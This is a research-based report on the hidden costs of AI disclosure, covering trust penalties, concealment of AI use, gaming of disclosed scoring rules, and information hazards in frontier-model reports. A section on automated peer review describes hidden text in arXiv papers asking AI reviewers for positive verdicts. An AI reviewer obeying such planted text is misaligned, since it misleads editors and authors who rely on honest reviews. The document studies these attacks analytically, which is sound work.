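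A detailed notice might reassure readers if a brief one makes them imagine the worst. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, using short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles without a notice. One group then read eight with a one-line notice about AI use, and another read eight with a paragraph listing what the AI had done, along with a statement that a human had reviewed the article and an address for reporting errors. After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source, and after every four they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

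| | No notice | One line | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles only | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Source checks per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Willing to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Detailed notices led readers to trust articles less and check them more, but the fall in trust was statistically significant only for lifestyle articles, and the rise in checking only for political ones. Subscriptions fell significantly only when the detailed notice disclosed heavy AI use.

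The study is small. Prajod and colleagues recruited 40 people around a research institute, all with some experience of AI, and analysed 34. They dropped the other six, who had missed or not read a notice in at least one session despite instructions to read it. The subscription rate of 28% is ten decisions out of 36. Since everyone saw the articles without notices first, some of the change could come from practice or tiredness.

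Extra source-checking is a benefit if it reflects healthy caution, but in interviews more participants said they had checked sources because the topic interested them than because of trust. Trust mattered more for subscriptions. Of the 34 participants, 22 said they preferred the detailed notice, so a newspaper may lose subscribers by giving readers the notice they ask for.

### When hiding AI use pays

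These findings create an incentive that a little algebra makes clear. Let *D* be the trust a person loses by admitting AI use, *E* the larger amount she loses if someone exposes her, and *q* the chance of exposure. If she cares only about trust, hiding is the better bet whenever

*q* < *D* ÷ *E*.

If being caught hiding AI use harms someone one and a half times as much as admitting it, hiding it does them less harm on average as long as the chance of being caught is below two-thirds. If being caught is three times as harmful, that threshold falls to one-third.

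The chance of exposure at which disclosure becomes the safer choice is far lower for some disclosers. In the health-message experiment by Long and colleagues, the institution kept its credibility when it disclosed AI use up front but lost a good deal of trust when the use came out later, so even a small chance of exposure could be enough. A freelance designer who loses a fifth of a client's trust by admitting AI use has much more reason to hide it and risk being found out.

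A disclosure rule can work by adding a sanction to *E* or by raising *q*, but it does not lower *D*, because the penalty remains when disclosure is mandatory. In The Conversation, the two Arizona researchers suggest that the threat of exposure can motivate people to comply if the organisation enforces its policy strictly, with tools such as AI detectors. Without enforcement, a rule relies on conscience, which motivates many people but is not included in the formula.

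### Creators who expect a label

Some people change their work when they expect it to carry an AI label. The main evidence comes from picture-making experiments by Jussupow, Bauer and colleagues, in which people who expected disclosure to a lay audience wrote shorter prompts and reported less effort. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, the resulting paper in *Information Systems Research*, calls this change an indirect effect because it happens before any audience sees the label.

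In the first stage of both experiments, participants made images with an AI tool under different disclosure conditions. In the second, other people rated the images. Jussupow et al. tracked prompt length, the number of prompts and the minutes spent, and asked creators whether the image felt like their own. Most creators who expected disclosure withdrew from the creative process and left image generation largely to the machine. The researchers trace this to impression management, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for people's efforts to control how others see them. Creators have less reason to try if they fear that the audience will give the machine all the credit.

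The images reflected this withdrawal. Raters noticed less human creativity in them, whether or not they saw a label. A disclosure requirement could therefore change the work a platform's users see even if the platform hid every label from them. In *All just in your head?*, an earlier project on the same question, graduate design students who expected disclosure handed more of the open-ended search for ideas to the AI.

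Audiences assume that people who use AI make less effort, and creators who anticipate that assumption do make less. Together with the trust penalty, this could make the assumption self-fulfilling. Rhein-Main-Universitäten reports a much weaker effect for expert juries, which suggests a way to avoid the problem, since participants presumably thought experts would recognise a skilful prompt.

### How much AI use authors disclose

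Researchers can study how often people conceal AI use by counting disclosure statements, estimating AI use from the text, or asking people. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, combined the first two methods. They examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had rules on AI, nearly all of which required disclosure. They also estimated AI use in 5.2 million papers by comparing the adjectives in their abstracts with those typical of human and AI writing.

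Of 75,172 papers published since 2023 with searchable full text, 76 (0.1%) disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but the estimated share of AI writing was then about 40 times as high, or roughly 17%. AI use grew equally fast in journals with and without an AI policy. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with policies, close to those journals' share of all papers, so there is little sign that policies made authors more open. Some policies may have been too recent to show an effect.

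The 40-to-one ratio does not mean that 39 of every 40 users broke a rule. The word-frequency method gives estimates for groups of papers and cannot distinguish a sentence that AI polished from one it invented. It can also misclassify formulaic or non-native English as AI writing. Some journals collect disclosures in cover letters or submission forms, which readers never see.

Cancer journals show a smaller gap. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector on manuscripts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. It flagged 23% of abstracts from 2024, compared with 0.22% of those submitted before ChatGPT, so few of the 2024 flags were false alarms. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, cites a report in *Nature* that fewer than 25% of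 authors disclosed their AI use, although the publisher required it. If that is a share of the authors who used AI, about one in four or five of them disclosed it.

Detectors can also give implausibly high estimates of AI use. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* cites an analysis of 196 orthopaedic articles that found AI text in 89.8% and disclosure in 1.0%, though all ten journals required disclosure. It warns that detectors often flag heavily edited human prose, and that some authors may not know which uses they have to report.

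The way a journal asks about AI use seems to strongly affect how often authors disclose it. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found that the share of engineering articles stating that AI had helped with the text rose from 1.1% in 2024 to 3.7% in 2025. Most of those statements came from one publisher, and Elsevier is known to ask authors for a separate declaration. Disclosure is much more common in computer science. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosure statements in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 and 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026. If authors disclose this often when a venue asks and the field accepts AI, fear of a penalty is unlikely to explain all the nondisclosure elsewhere.

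Even so, readers learn little from many of these statements. Authors mostly disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 researchers, who thought disclosure was more necessary when AI proposed hypotheses, built theories or generated data. The researchers also expected authors to take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but authors did not do so in 77% of the ICLR statements and 98% of the EMNLP statements.

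*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) offers an explanation based on argument alone. A disclosure stays on the scholarly record permanently, so it does the most harm to authors whose work is most likely to matter, and they have the strongest reason to understate how much they used AI. The conference statements fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if polishing were just the most common use of AI.

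### What workers say they hide

Surveys of workers depend on what people will admit. In a survey of 48,340 people worldwide by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57% said they hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own, according to Business Insider. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit* that the share of American workers who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026, in surveys by the software company WalkMe. Atlassian, another software company, found that nearly 80% of American knowledge workers were open about AI with their managers and peers.

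Surveys about forbidden tools disagree even more. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten British workers had used a tool their employer had banned or would disapprove of. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* describes a survey by the software firm PagerDuty, which found that 66% of office professionals had used tools they thought their employer did not permit. The gap suggests that wording and sampling affect the results a good deal. Several of the firms behind these surveys also sell products for managing AI at work.

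These figures don't measure how often workers break disclosure rules, because workers who never mention AI may not be required to, and those who hide it from their bosses may also hide it from pollsters.

Employees hide their AI use for several reasons. In WalkMe's 2025 survey, 48.8% had hidden it to avoid judgement, and Fortune (2025) reports that the figure was 53.4% among top executives. eMarketer's *AI at work* covers a survey in which 36% of those who kept AI secret liked having a "secret advantage". BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* summarises another, in which workers under 29 worried about looking as if they were cutting corners, while many older workers saw no need to say anything. Removing the trust penalty would encourage the worried workers to disclose their AI use, but not those who enjoy the advantage.

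### Whether the penalty fades

By spring 2026, 94% of the American knowledge workers in Atlassian's survey used AI at work, but admitting it still carried a penalty. In an Atlassian experiment, 961 such workers judged the same email summarising a business proposal. Those who read that the writer had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend her for a prominent project. This suggests that the penalty doesn't depend only on how unusual AI use is. When she said that AI helped her support the team and the client, 51% would recommend her, compared with 43% when she said it saved her time, but she did better still when she didn't mention AI.

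A team's acceptance of AI seems to matter more than how often people use it. Participants whose teams celebrated AI use saw disclosers as hardly lazier than people who did not mention AI, and as more efficient. Atlassian recommends changing workplace culture on this basis. But it did not assign people to teams at random, and those who already admire AI probably gather in teams that celebrate it. Atlassian also benefits if employers embrace AI.

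Machine-learning experts rated research summaries as more trustworthy and of higher quality when a notice disclosed AI's role. *LLM or Human?* reports that many of them favoured disclosure on principle, and that without a notice they were distracted by looking for robotic phrases and words AI often uses, such as "delve". When readers already suspect that any text may involve AI, an honest notice can settle the question and let them concentrate on the content.

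Those who accept AI assistance may not accept work that AI did alone. Some scientific venues now use AI systems as reviewers, and *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that these reviewers did not mark papers down for disclosing AI assistance. Some marked papers down when an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all did when AI had done everything. Human audiences are less forgiving. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a clear penalty for messages that AI had written and for those it had only helped with, and a music experiment described by FIU News found that fame does not protect established artists from such a penalty.

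### Advertising tests

Advertisers feared that compulsory labels would reduce sales. MediaScience, a research firm, showed 900 Americans a video advertisement with one of four AI labels or none. TV Technology's *Study* reports no significant difference in brand choice, brand attitude, liking or perceived production quality. The labels did inform viewers, and text shown throughout the advertisement raised awareness of its AI origin by 36%. MediaScience also developed MediaPET.ai, an AI video platform that was involved in the study, so it has a commercial interest in reassuring advertisers. The test could also have missed a modest negative effect, because each of the five groups had perhaps 180 people.

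The Decoder reports that telling consumers an advertisement was AI-generated cut clicks by 31%. Without disclosure, fully AI-made banners attracted 19% more clicks than human-made ones in a field study on Google's advertising network. If the 31% loss applies to those banners, a label would turn their 19% advantage into a deficit of about 18%. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) cites another advertising study that found effects in both directions.

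Legitimacy may explain why the penalty is less consistent here. Few viewers imagine that a shampoo company made its own commercial with great care, so they learn little about anyone's dedication from a label. An investor deciding whether to trust the company with money may read the same label differently, as the 18% drop in the Arizona experiments suggests.

### Whether disclosers deserve the penalty

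The trust penalty is a hidden cost only if it exceeds what the discloser deserves. If a student expects her professor to read her essay and learns from a notice that software graded it, the notice has corrected a false belief, and she has reason to trust the professor less. Concealing AI use looks worse, because it adds deception to whatever effort the person saved. Bradford interviewed Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville about He and Bu's findings for *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*. He and Bu had described authors' reluctance to disclose as a "cautious approach". Glynn replied, "I would describe it as a lie," and compared concealment to hiding a conflict of interest.

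That argument better justifies penalising people whose AI use is exposed than people who admit it. Atlassian's participants all judged the same email, and Schilke and Reimann's marked people down even for using AI to proofread, which few would call a failure of effort. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) suggests that disclosing only that someone used a model can trigger a negative judgement before readers can see how she checked the output. Describing her checks would at least let readers judge her on the right grounds. It might not make them kinder, since participants in the Arizona study still lost trust when human review was mentioned, and the detailed news notice also lowered trust.

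People judge someone who discloses using AI against someone who says nothing, and they tend to assume that the second person worked unaided. If she used AI too, the extra trust she receives comes from not disclosing it, not from greater effort.

### When the honest pay and the concealers gain

Economists call the resulting problem adverse selection. In George Akerlof's 1970 example, buyers of used cars cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer an average price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw their cars, which lowers the average further. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) applies this to scholarship and concludes that voluntary disclosure will not become a workable standard.

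Suppose 60 of 100 employees use AI and 15 of them admit it. Of the 85 who say nothing, 45 (53%) also use it. A manager who assumes that those 85 work unaided marks down the 15 who disclosed and overrates the 45 who didn't. If ten of the 15 notice this and stop disclosing, the share of AI users in the silent group rises to 58%. The manager then knows less about who uses AI, and the five who still disclose look more unusual.

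She could suspect everyone who says nothing. That would remove the advantage of hiding AI use, but it would also hurt the 40 people who worked without AI and can't prove it. Peer review already has a similar problem. Many journals forbid reviewers to use AI, so a reviewer who used it can't disclose it without admitting a violation, and a reviewer who didn't use it can't prove that.

Adverse selection requires a judge who cannot detect AI use or assess the work directly, who penalizes admitted AI use more than it deserves, and who assumes that silence means no AI was used. Exposure must also be rare enough to make hiding AI use worth the risk. A programmer whose code has to pass thorough tests has less to fear from admitting that AI wrote it, because her employer can check the results. The machine-learning experts did not assume that silence meant no AI was used, so disclosure gained their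 trust. Adverse selection is most likely in work whose quality is hard to see, such as a reference letter, a grade or a literature review.

The simplest remedy is to ask everyone the same specific question, including those who used no AI. An author who used AI would then have to lie to hide it, whereas she can leave out a voluntary statement without lying. Mohapatra and Pruthi would go further and sort research tasks into those where disclosure is mandatory, recommended or optional. If disclosing spelling correction were optional, fewer people would be penalized for trivial help, and readers would learn more from a disclosure.

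Stricter enforcement with detectors would raise the chance of exposure more for some researchers than for others. In the cancer journals, authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use generative AI, and the detector could not distinguish translation from text that AI had written from scratch. A rule that treated the two kinds of text alike would mostly catch researchers working in a second language.

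## Applicants and borrowers who are told how they are scored

A job applicant or borrower who learns that software will score her may be able to game the score, changing it without changing the quality it is meant to measure. She therefore has more room to respond than a worker who admits using AI, who can do little about what other people then think of her.

Disclosure rules differ in how much they help an applicant. A bare notice that AI is assessing her, like the one the EU's AI Act will require, leaves her to guess what the system rewards. By contrast, New York City's hiring-audit law makes employers name the qualifications and characteristics the software will assess, and the EU's data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

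### The Jury and the Contestant

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe the problem as a game. The Jury, which could be a bank, an employer or a public agency, moves first and chooses a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant learns something about the rule and may alter her data, at a cost, before the Jury sees them. In a simplified form, if her true data are *x*, she presents the data *y* that maximise

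*V* × *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*),

where *V* is what acceptance is worth to her, *f*(*y*) is 1 if the rule accepts her and 0 if it does not, and *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of the alteration. The Jury wants its decisions to match what each person deserved on her original data. A rule that worked well on old data will be too lenient once people respond to it, so the Jury has to choose one that gives the right results after they have responded.

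Suppose a lender scores applicants out of 100, and those whose true score is 60 or more are good risks. Approval is worth 20 to each applicant, and raising the measured score costs 2 a point, so nobody will pay for more than ten points. If the lender publishes a threshold of 60, anyone whose true score is 50 or more can reach it, so the lender approves all the bad risks between 50 and 60.

The lender can restore the right selection by raising the threshold to 70. Good risks can still reach it, and reaching it would cost everyone else more than approval is worth. But good risks who score between 60 and 70 have to pay to raise their scores. If there are 100 of them, spread evenly over that range, they pay 10 each on average, or 1,000 in total, which is half of what their approvals are worth. None of that spending makes anyone more likely to repay a loan. They would have paid nothing if the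 threshold had been 60 and stayed secret.

Suppose that each extra point costs members of a poorer group 4, perhaps because they have less spare time or nobody to advise them. They will raise their scores by at most five points, so a threshold of 70 rejects the good risks among them whose scores start between 60 and 65. Lowering the threshold would only change who is harmed by the mistakes.

| Published threshold | Better-off applicants pass from | Poorer applicants pass from | Mistakes |
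|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 55 | Approves bad risks in both groups |
| 65 | 55 | 60 | Approves better-off bad risks from 55 to 60 |
| 67 | 57 | 62 | Approves better-off bad risks from 57 to 60; rejects poorer good risks from 60 to 62 |
| 70 | 60 | 65 | Rejects poorer good risks from 60 to 65 |

No single threshold is right for both groups, because the lowest score from which an applicant can pass always differs by five points between them. Separate thresholds of 70 and 65 would work, but the lender would need to know what each applicant pays, and the law may forbid treating the groups differently.

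This lender has to adjust only one number, while real scoring rules combine many features, some much easier to change than others. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that come close to the best possible rule for certain kinds of cost, including the lender's case when everyone pays the same price. In general, though, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can find even a rule that small changes wouldn't improve, unless two classes of problem that computer scientists believe to be different are the same. These are worst-case results, and a lender can often manage with a rule that is good but not nearly optimal.

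### Paying Kenyans to look rich

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested how people respond to a real scoring rule. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that imitated Kenya's popular lending apps, which judge borrowers by how they use their phones. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid participants according to the app's predictions. In some weeks, for example, a participant could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, if the app predicted that she had a high income.

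The researchers first observed people in weeks without incentives, then paid them to change one behaviour at a time to learn how hard each was to change. The number of texts sent was the easiest to change, and was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people called during working hours.

In the last stage, the researchers randomly varied whether participants knew the rule. Participants always saw the target and the reward, and under disclosure they also saw the formula in plain language and a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn. The researchers also compared an ordinary rule, designed on the assumption that people would go on using their phones as before, with a robust rule, designed to allow for gaming in the way Hardt and colleagues propose.

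In the researchers' model, a behaviour shifts by *w* ÷ *c*, where *w* is the payment for each action and *c* measures how steeply the cost of changing that behaviour rises. The ordinary rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. Since *c* for texts was 0.035, a typical participant should have sent about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents per text, which reduces the expected shift to about three texts. It relied mainly on outgoing calls, which are harder to fake.

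People who did not know the rule often guessed wrong. When the researchers paid them to look rich, they made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although the change was not statistically significant. Across all the targets, which included intelligence and marital status, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when the rules were secret and 75.4% when they were disclosed.

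The table gives the typical gap between what the app paid a person and what it should have paid, given her true characteristics.

| | Secret rule | Disclosed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure increased the error of the ordinary rule by 23%. Switching to the robust rule and disclosing that instead would have limited the increase to 9.3%. Both estimates are rather imprecise, with 95% intervals of roughly 11% to 35% and 1% to 18%, respectively.

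The ordinary rule also predicted income poorly even before disclosure. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. A lender with better data might lose more accuracy from disclosure because it has more to lose, or it might lose less if its data are harder to fake.

Another result makes the 23% figure less certain. In the online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) repeat the comparison without participants whom they had earlier paid to change the same behaviours. In this sample, the ordinary rule's error was lower under disclosure ($4.68) than under secrecy ($5.12). This is hardly evidence that disclosure improves predictions, because the difference from the main result comes almost entirely from the secret weeks, for which the estimate is very noisy. But it suggests that the effect of disclosure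 on error depends on which participants are included.

The Kenyan results support the concern, based on the model, that gaming is harder for some people than for others. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change her behaviour twice as easily as someone at the 10th. People who described themselves as good with technology had an advantage of only about 9%, so most of the difference had other causes, which a lender could not easily observe and allow for.

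Secrecy doesn't reliably prevent gaming either. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for several months, worked out its algorithm and took $30,000 in a day. Explanations of individual decisions can also reveal parts of a secret rule. Firms therefore tend to refit their rules periodically. In a simulation, refitting to only the latest data alternated endlessly between two bad rules, because people gained by abandoning the behaviour each new rule relied on. Refitting to all the data collected so far worked much better, though its final squared error of 7.19 was still higher than the robust rule's 6.86.

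### Candidates who guess what AI wants

Job candidates who learn only that AI will assess them are in much the same position as the Kenyans who had to guess. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people, which found that such candidates present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than those who expect a human assessor.

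In one study, 1,138 people described twice, at least four days apart, how they approach tasks. The first time, those who expected an AI assessor rated their analytical thinking at 5.85 on a seven-point scale, those who expected a human assessor at 5.60, and those who expected no assessment at 5.42. If 5.42 is close to the truth, people exaggerated more than twice as much for an AI assessor as for a human one.

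Goergen and colleagues then calculated that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would pass when assessed by AI but not when assessed by a human. That figure probably overstates the effect of the notice, because some people answer the same question differently a few days later whoever is assessing them.

Nothing depends on how people describe themselves in an imaginary application, so the researchers also ran studies with real consequences. They truthfully told 1,789 people that their answers would decide whether they joined an exclusive pool of research participants. Each person ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well the attributes described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes could add up to anything from 10 (all four at the top) to 26, so a lower total meant a more analytical self-description. The median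 total was 16 when an algorithm was the assessor and 18 when a person was. The researchers also advertised a real event-planning job on the freelance platform Upwork. The 278 applicants rated themselves 4.41 out of 7 for analytical thinking in the AI version and 4.02 in the human version, though the platform did not allow strict random assignment. These effects are modest, and the studies did not test whether employers ended up choosing worse people.

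People seem to present themselves as more analytical to AI than to a human mainly because they believe AI prioritizes analysis and can't appreciate feeling or intuition. The effect disappeared when researchers asked people to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. When researchers told participants that it was a mistake to think algorithms could not process emotions, and asked them to explain why, participants presented themselves as slightly less analytical than they did to a human.

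A bare notice therefore does hidden harm that a fuller notice might reduce. A nursing applicant who hides her warmth because she thinks software will ignore it may hurt her own chances and mislead the hospital. Telling her what the system looks for would correct the mistake, but it would also help her fake the right answer. It may be safer to tell applicants that AI will handle the first stages but a human will make the final decision. The effect was about half as large when candidates were told this.

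Saying nothing would not solve the problem, because candidates already suspect software is involved. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 applicants who had taken a recruitment company's game-based tests. The company had not told them who or what assessed them. On a scale from 1 (entirely human) to 7 (entirely algorithmic), their average guess was 4.69. Those who suspected an algorithm more strongly were slightly more likely to say they had adjusted their behaviour.

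### Hidden text for automated reviewers

Some people try to influence the software directly. They ask for a favourable verdict in text that a human reader of the document is unlikely to notice but an automated reviewer will process. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 research papers on the preprint server arXiv that contained such text. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three a request for a recommendation to accept, two a request for both, and three a longer outline of strengths to praise. Eighteen is a minimum, because it includes only attempts discovered in public manuscripts.

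*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (September 2026) reports that these attempts can change the result in controlled studies, though some AI reviewers remain highly vulnerable and others are considerably more resistant. It also describes methods that are harder to call cheating. In one study, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. Editors usually encourage authors to polish their prose, but doing so to raise a score does not improve the research.

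Job applicants have a similar incentive wherever software reads their applications. Goergen and colleagues cite reports of candidates who edit their materials to "beat the bots" and take classes on how to get past automated filters.

Disclosure is only part of the reason authors hide text in their submissions. Even where a journal forbids reviewers to use AI, an author may hide text because she suspects that one of them will. A notice that AI reads every submission would still give her more reason to try. If she had put the chance of an AI reader at 30%, the notice would more than triple her expected gain from hiding text.

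Raising the threshold, as the lender does, would not help a journal. It works for the lender because a large change in the score takes more effort than a small one, but adding hidden text takes almost no effort, however bad the paper is. A journal needs reviewing software that resists such text, or a human who reads the paper. Keeping the software secret would still let anyone who guessed that it was in use exploit the weakness.

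### When adaptation helps

Some changes in applicants' data are real improvements, although Hardt and colleagues treat them all as gaming the score. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people named the hope of a larger digital loan as one of their top five reasons for saving in mobile accounts. A borrower who builds up savings to impress a lender may become a better credit risk.

The distinction changes what the lender in the example should do. If an applicant at 50 raises her true score to 60, she becomes a good risk and the lender should approve her. Raising the threshold to 70 would then be a mistake, because applicants between 50 and 60 could not qualify and would have no reason to improve.

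Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied when a scoring rule can lead people to improve instead of gaming it. For example, a student might raise her exam mark by studying or by memorising likely questions. If studying also improves her coursework, the teacher can make studying the better choice by giving coursework more weight. As *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior* summarises their result, if any reasonable rule can encourage the desired kind of effort, a weighted sum of the measurements can too. Such a rule is easy to publish, and it has to be public to work, because people can't respond to incentives they don't know about. But sometimes no rule will work, for example if memorising raises every mark with less effort than studying.

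Even pure gaming can help the decision-maker if the people it wants to select are better at it. Effort then becomes a signal, much as a degree can show an employer that someone is capable even if she learned nothing useful. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, an ordinary rule had a squared error of 24.62 before anyone gamed it. The error fell to 20.47 when the desired people found gaming easier than others did, and rose to 80.12 when they found it harder. In a separate model published in 2023, Qiaochu Wang and three co-authors identified conditions under which a firm gains by publishing its algorithm, because users then invest in characteristics that the firm values, though the users were not always better off.

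A lender looking for organised borrowers may benefit from disclosing its scoring rule, since organised people are more likely to read and follow it. A benefits agency looking for fraud probably won't, because practised fraudsters are likely to be better at gaming the rule than people who make mistakes on a form.

### Secrecy in public agencies

Public agencies have some reason to fear gaming. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who was eligible for a welfare programme. Manipulation then reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning them by 16% in a later survey, to seem poorer.

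These examples involve things that people report or that officials record. Few agencies check whether their own scores are equally easy to game, and intuition is a poor substitute for checking. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers in related fields, to predict how Kenyans would change their phone use for money. They generally underestimated the cost of gaming, and their estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. The researchers' own model also overestimated the effect of disclosing the ordinary rules, predicting that the typical error would rise to $7.78, but the actual figure was $4.64. For the robust rules, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13.

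An agency could run a similar trial before deciding whether to publish. The trial would measure how readily people change each characteristic and estimate the resulting damage, without revealing which characteristics count or how much.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Kenyan team itself discovered that the robust rules it had used before 21 January 2020 relied on a calculation in which one component was inverted. The effect was small, but a rejected borrower could not have found the error, because she would not have had the rule or the calculation behind it.

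In France, a dispute over the family benefits agency, CNAF, involves both gaming and bias. CNAF gives recipients a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that it has overpaid them, and uses it to decide whom to check (Amnesty International, 2024). The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and others have asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to rule on the practice. CNAF at first refused to release the source code of the model in use, but published its current code on 15 January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). CNAF presents this as a step towards transparency and the first time the code has been available online. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court that, in a filing five days later, CNAF still defended the secrecy of the disputed system's code and did not mention the publication.

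The usual argument for keeping such a score secret is that a fraudster who knew what raised it could change her answers to avoid a check. CNAF (2026) reports that it finds fraud in 7% of the checks its model triggers. The other 93% mostly reach people who made honest mistakes or none at all, and who have little reason to evade the model. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because the model still accounts for 26% of the fraud that CNAF detects, and the figures omit anyone who evades it.

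The evidence of bias came from documents other than the code. La Quadrature du Net obtained and submitted to the court an internal CNAF study from 2025 that, by the group's account, recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects. CNAF (2025) also published notes from a working group of its ethics committee, which discussed discriminatory bias in the new model and why some people are over-represented among the high scores. Code shows which characteristics count, but outsiders also need results for different groups to see whom the model burdens. An agency can publish those results with little risk of gaming, because knowing that single parents, for example, receive high scores does not tell a single parent how to lower hers.

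According to the same notes, the Council of Europe has gone further, urging agencies since 2017 to abandon targeting models. Agencies would then have to select people at random or rigorously justify any other method. Nobody can game a random draw, so an agency could explain it in full. But random selection would find fewer errors per check than a model that works, and would subject more people with correct files to scrutiny.

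CNAF's decision to publish could help show how much disclosure leads people to game the system. If recipients game the new model, its checks should find fewer errors over time. But a fall would be difficult to attribute to gaming, because the agency introduced the new model in the same month as it published the code, and a reform of income declarations has reduced the number of errors to find. CNAF says that people now confirm 96% of declarations without asking for a correction. A better test would check a random sample of recipients every year and measure what share of the overpayments in that sample the model would have flagged. If that share fell steadily while the model and the declarations stayed the same, it would be reasonable evidence that people had learned to avoid being flagged.

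## Public reports on the most capable models

Developers of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, now have to publish how they look for dangers in their models and summarise what they find. More detail makes it easier for outsiders to check the developer, but it can also help an attacker. While a borrower who learns how a lender scores people can cheat that lender, an attacker who uses information from a report on a frontier model could harm people who have never used the model.

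### When true information does harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "information hazard", distinguishes several ways in which spreading true information can be risky. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no such details, because knowing that something is possible may be enough to guide a capable person. An attention hazard can come from facts that are already public, because discussing the most worrying of the countless ways to do harm saves an attacker the trouble of searching for them.

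Bostrom set out to catalogue these harms without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to weigh the two for AI research. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. Defenders may also have the knowledge already or be unable to use it. The benefit to them also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how easily it spreads.

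A simple model shows how these factors interact. Suppose *a* attackers already know of a weakness, publication would inform another *g*, and it would lead defenders to protect a share *s* of the targets. If each attacker makes one attempt, and defenders would otherwise do nothing, publication reduces harm when

(*a* + *g*) × (1 − *s*) < *a*, which is the same as *s* > *g* ÷ (*a* + *g*).

If 50 attackers already know and 150 are in the Goldilocks zone, defenders must protect more than 75% of targets to reduce successful attacks. An automatic software update might reach 95%, which would cut successful attacks from 50 to 10. But if the only defence is for people to stop trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, and 20% manage it, successful attacks rise to 160.

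Shevlane and Dafoe use much the same contrast. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to everyone. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice to obtain money exploited a habit that people rely on every day and nobody can update remotely. Physical locks can be just as hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

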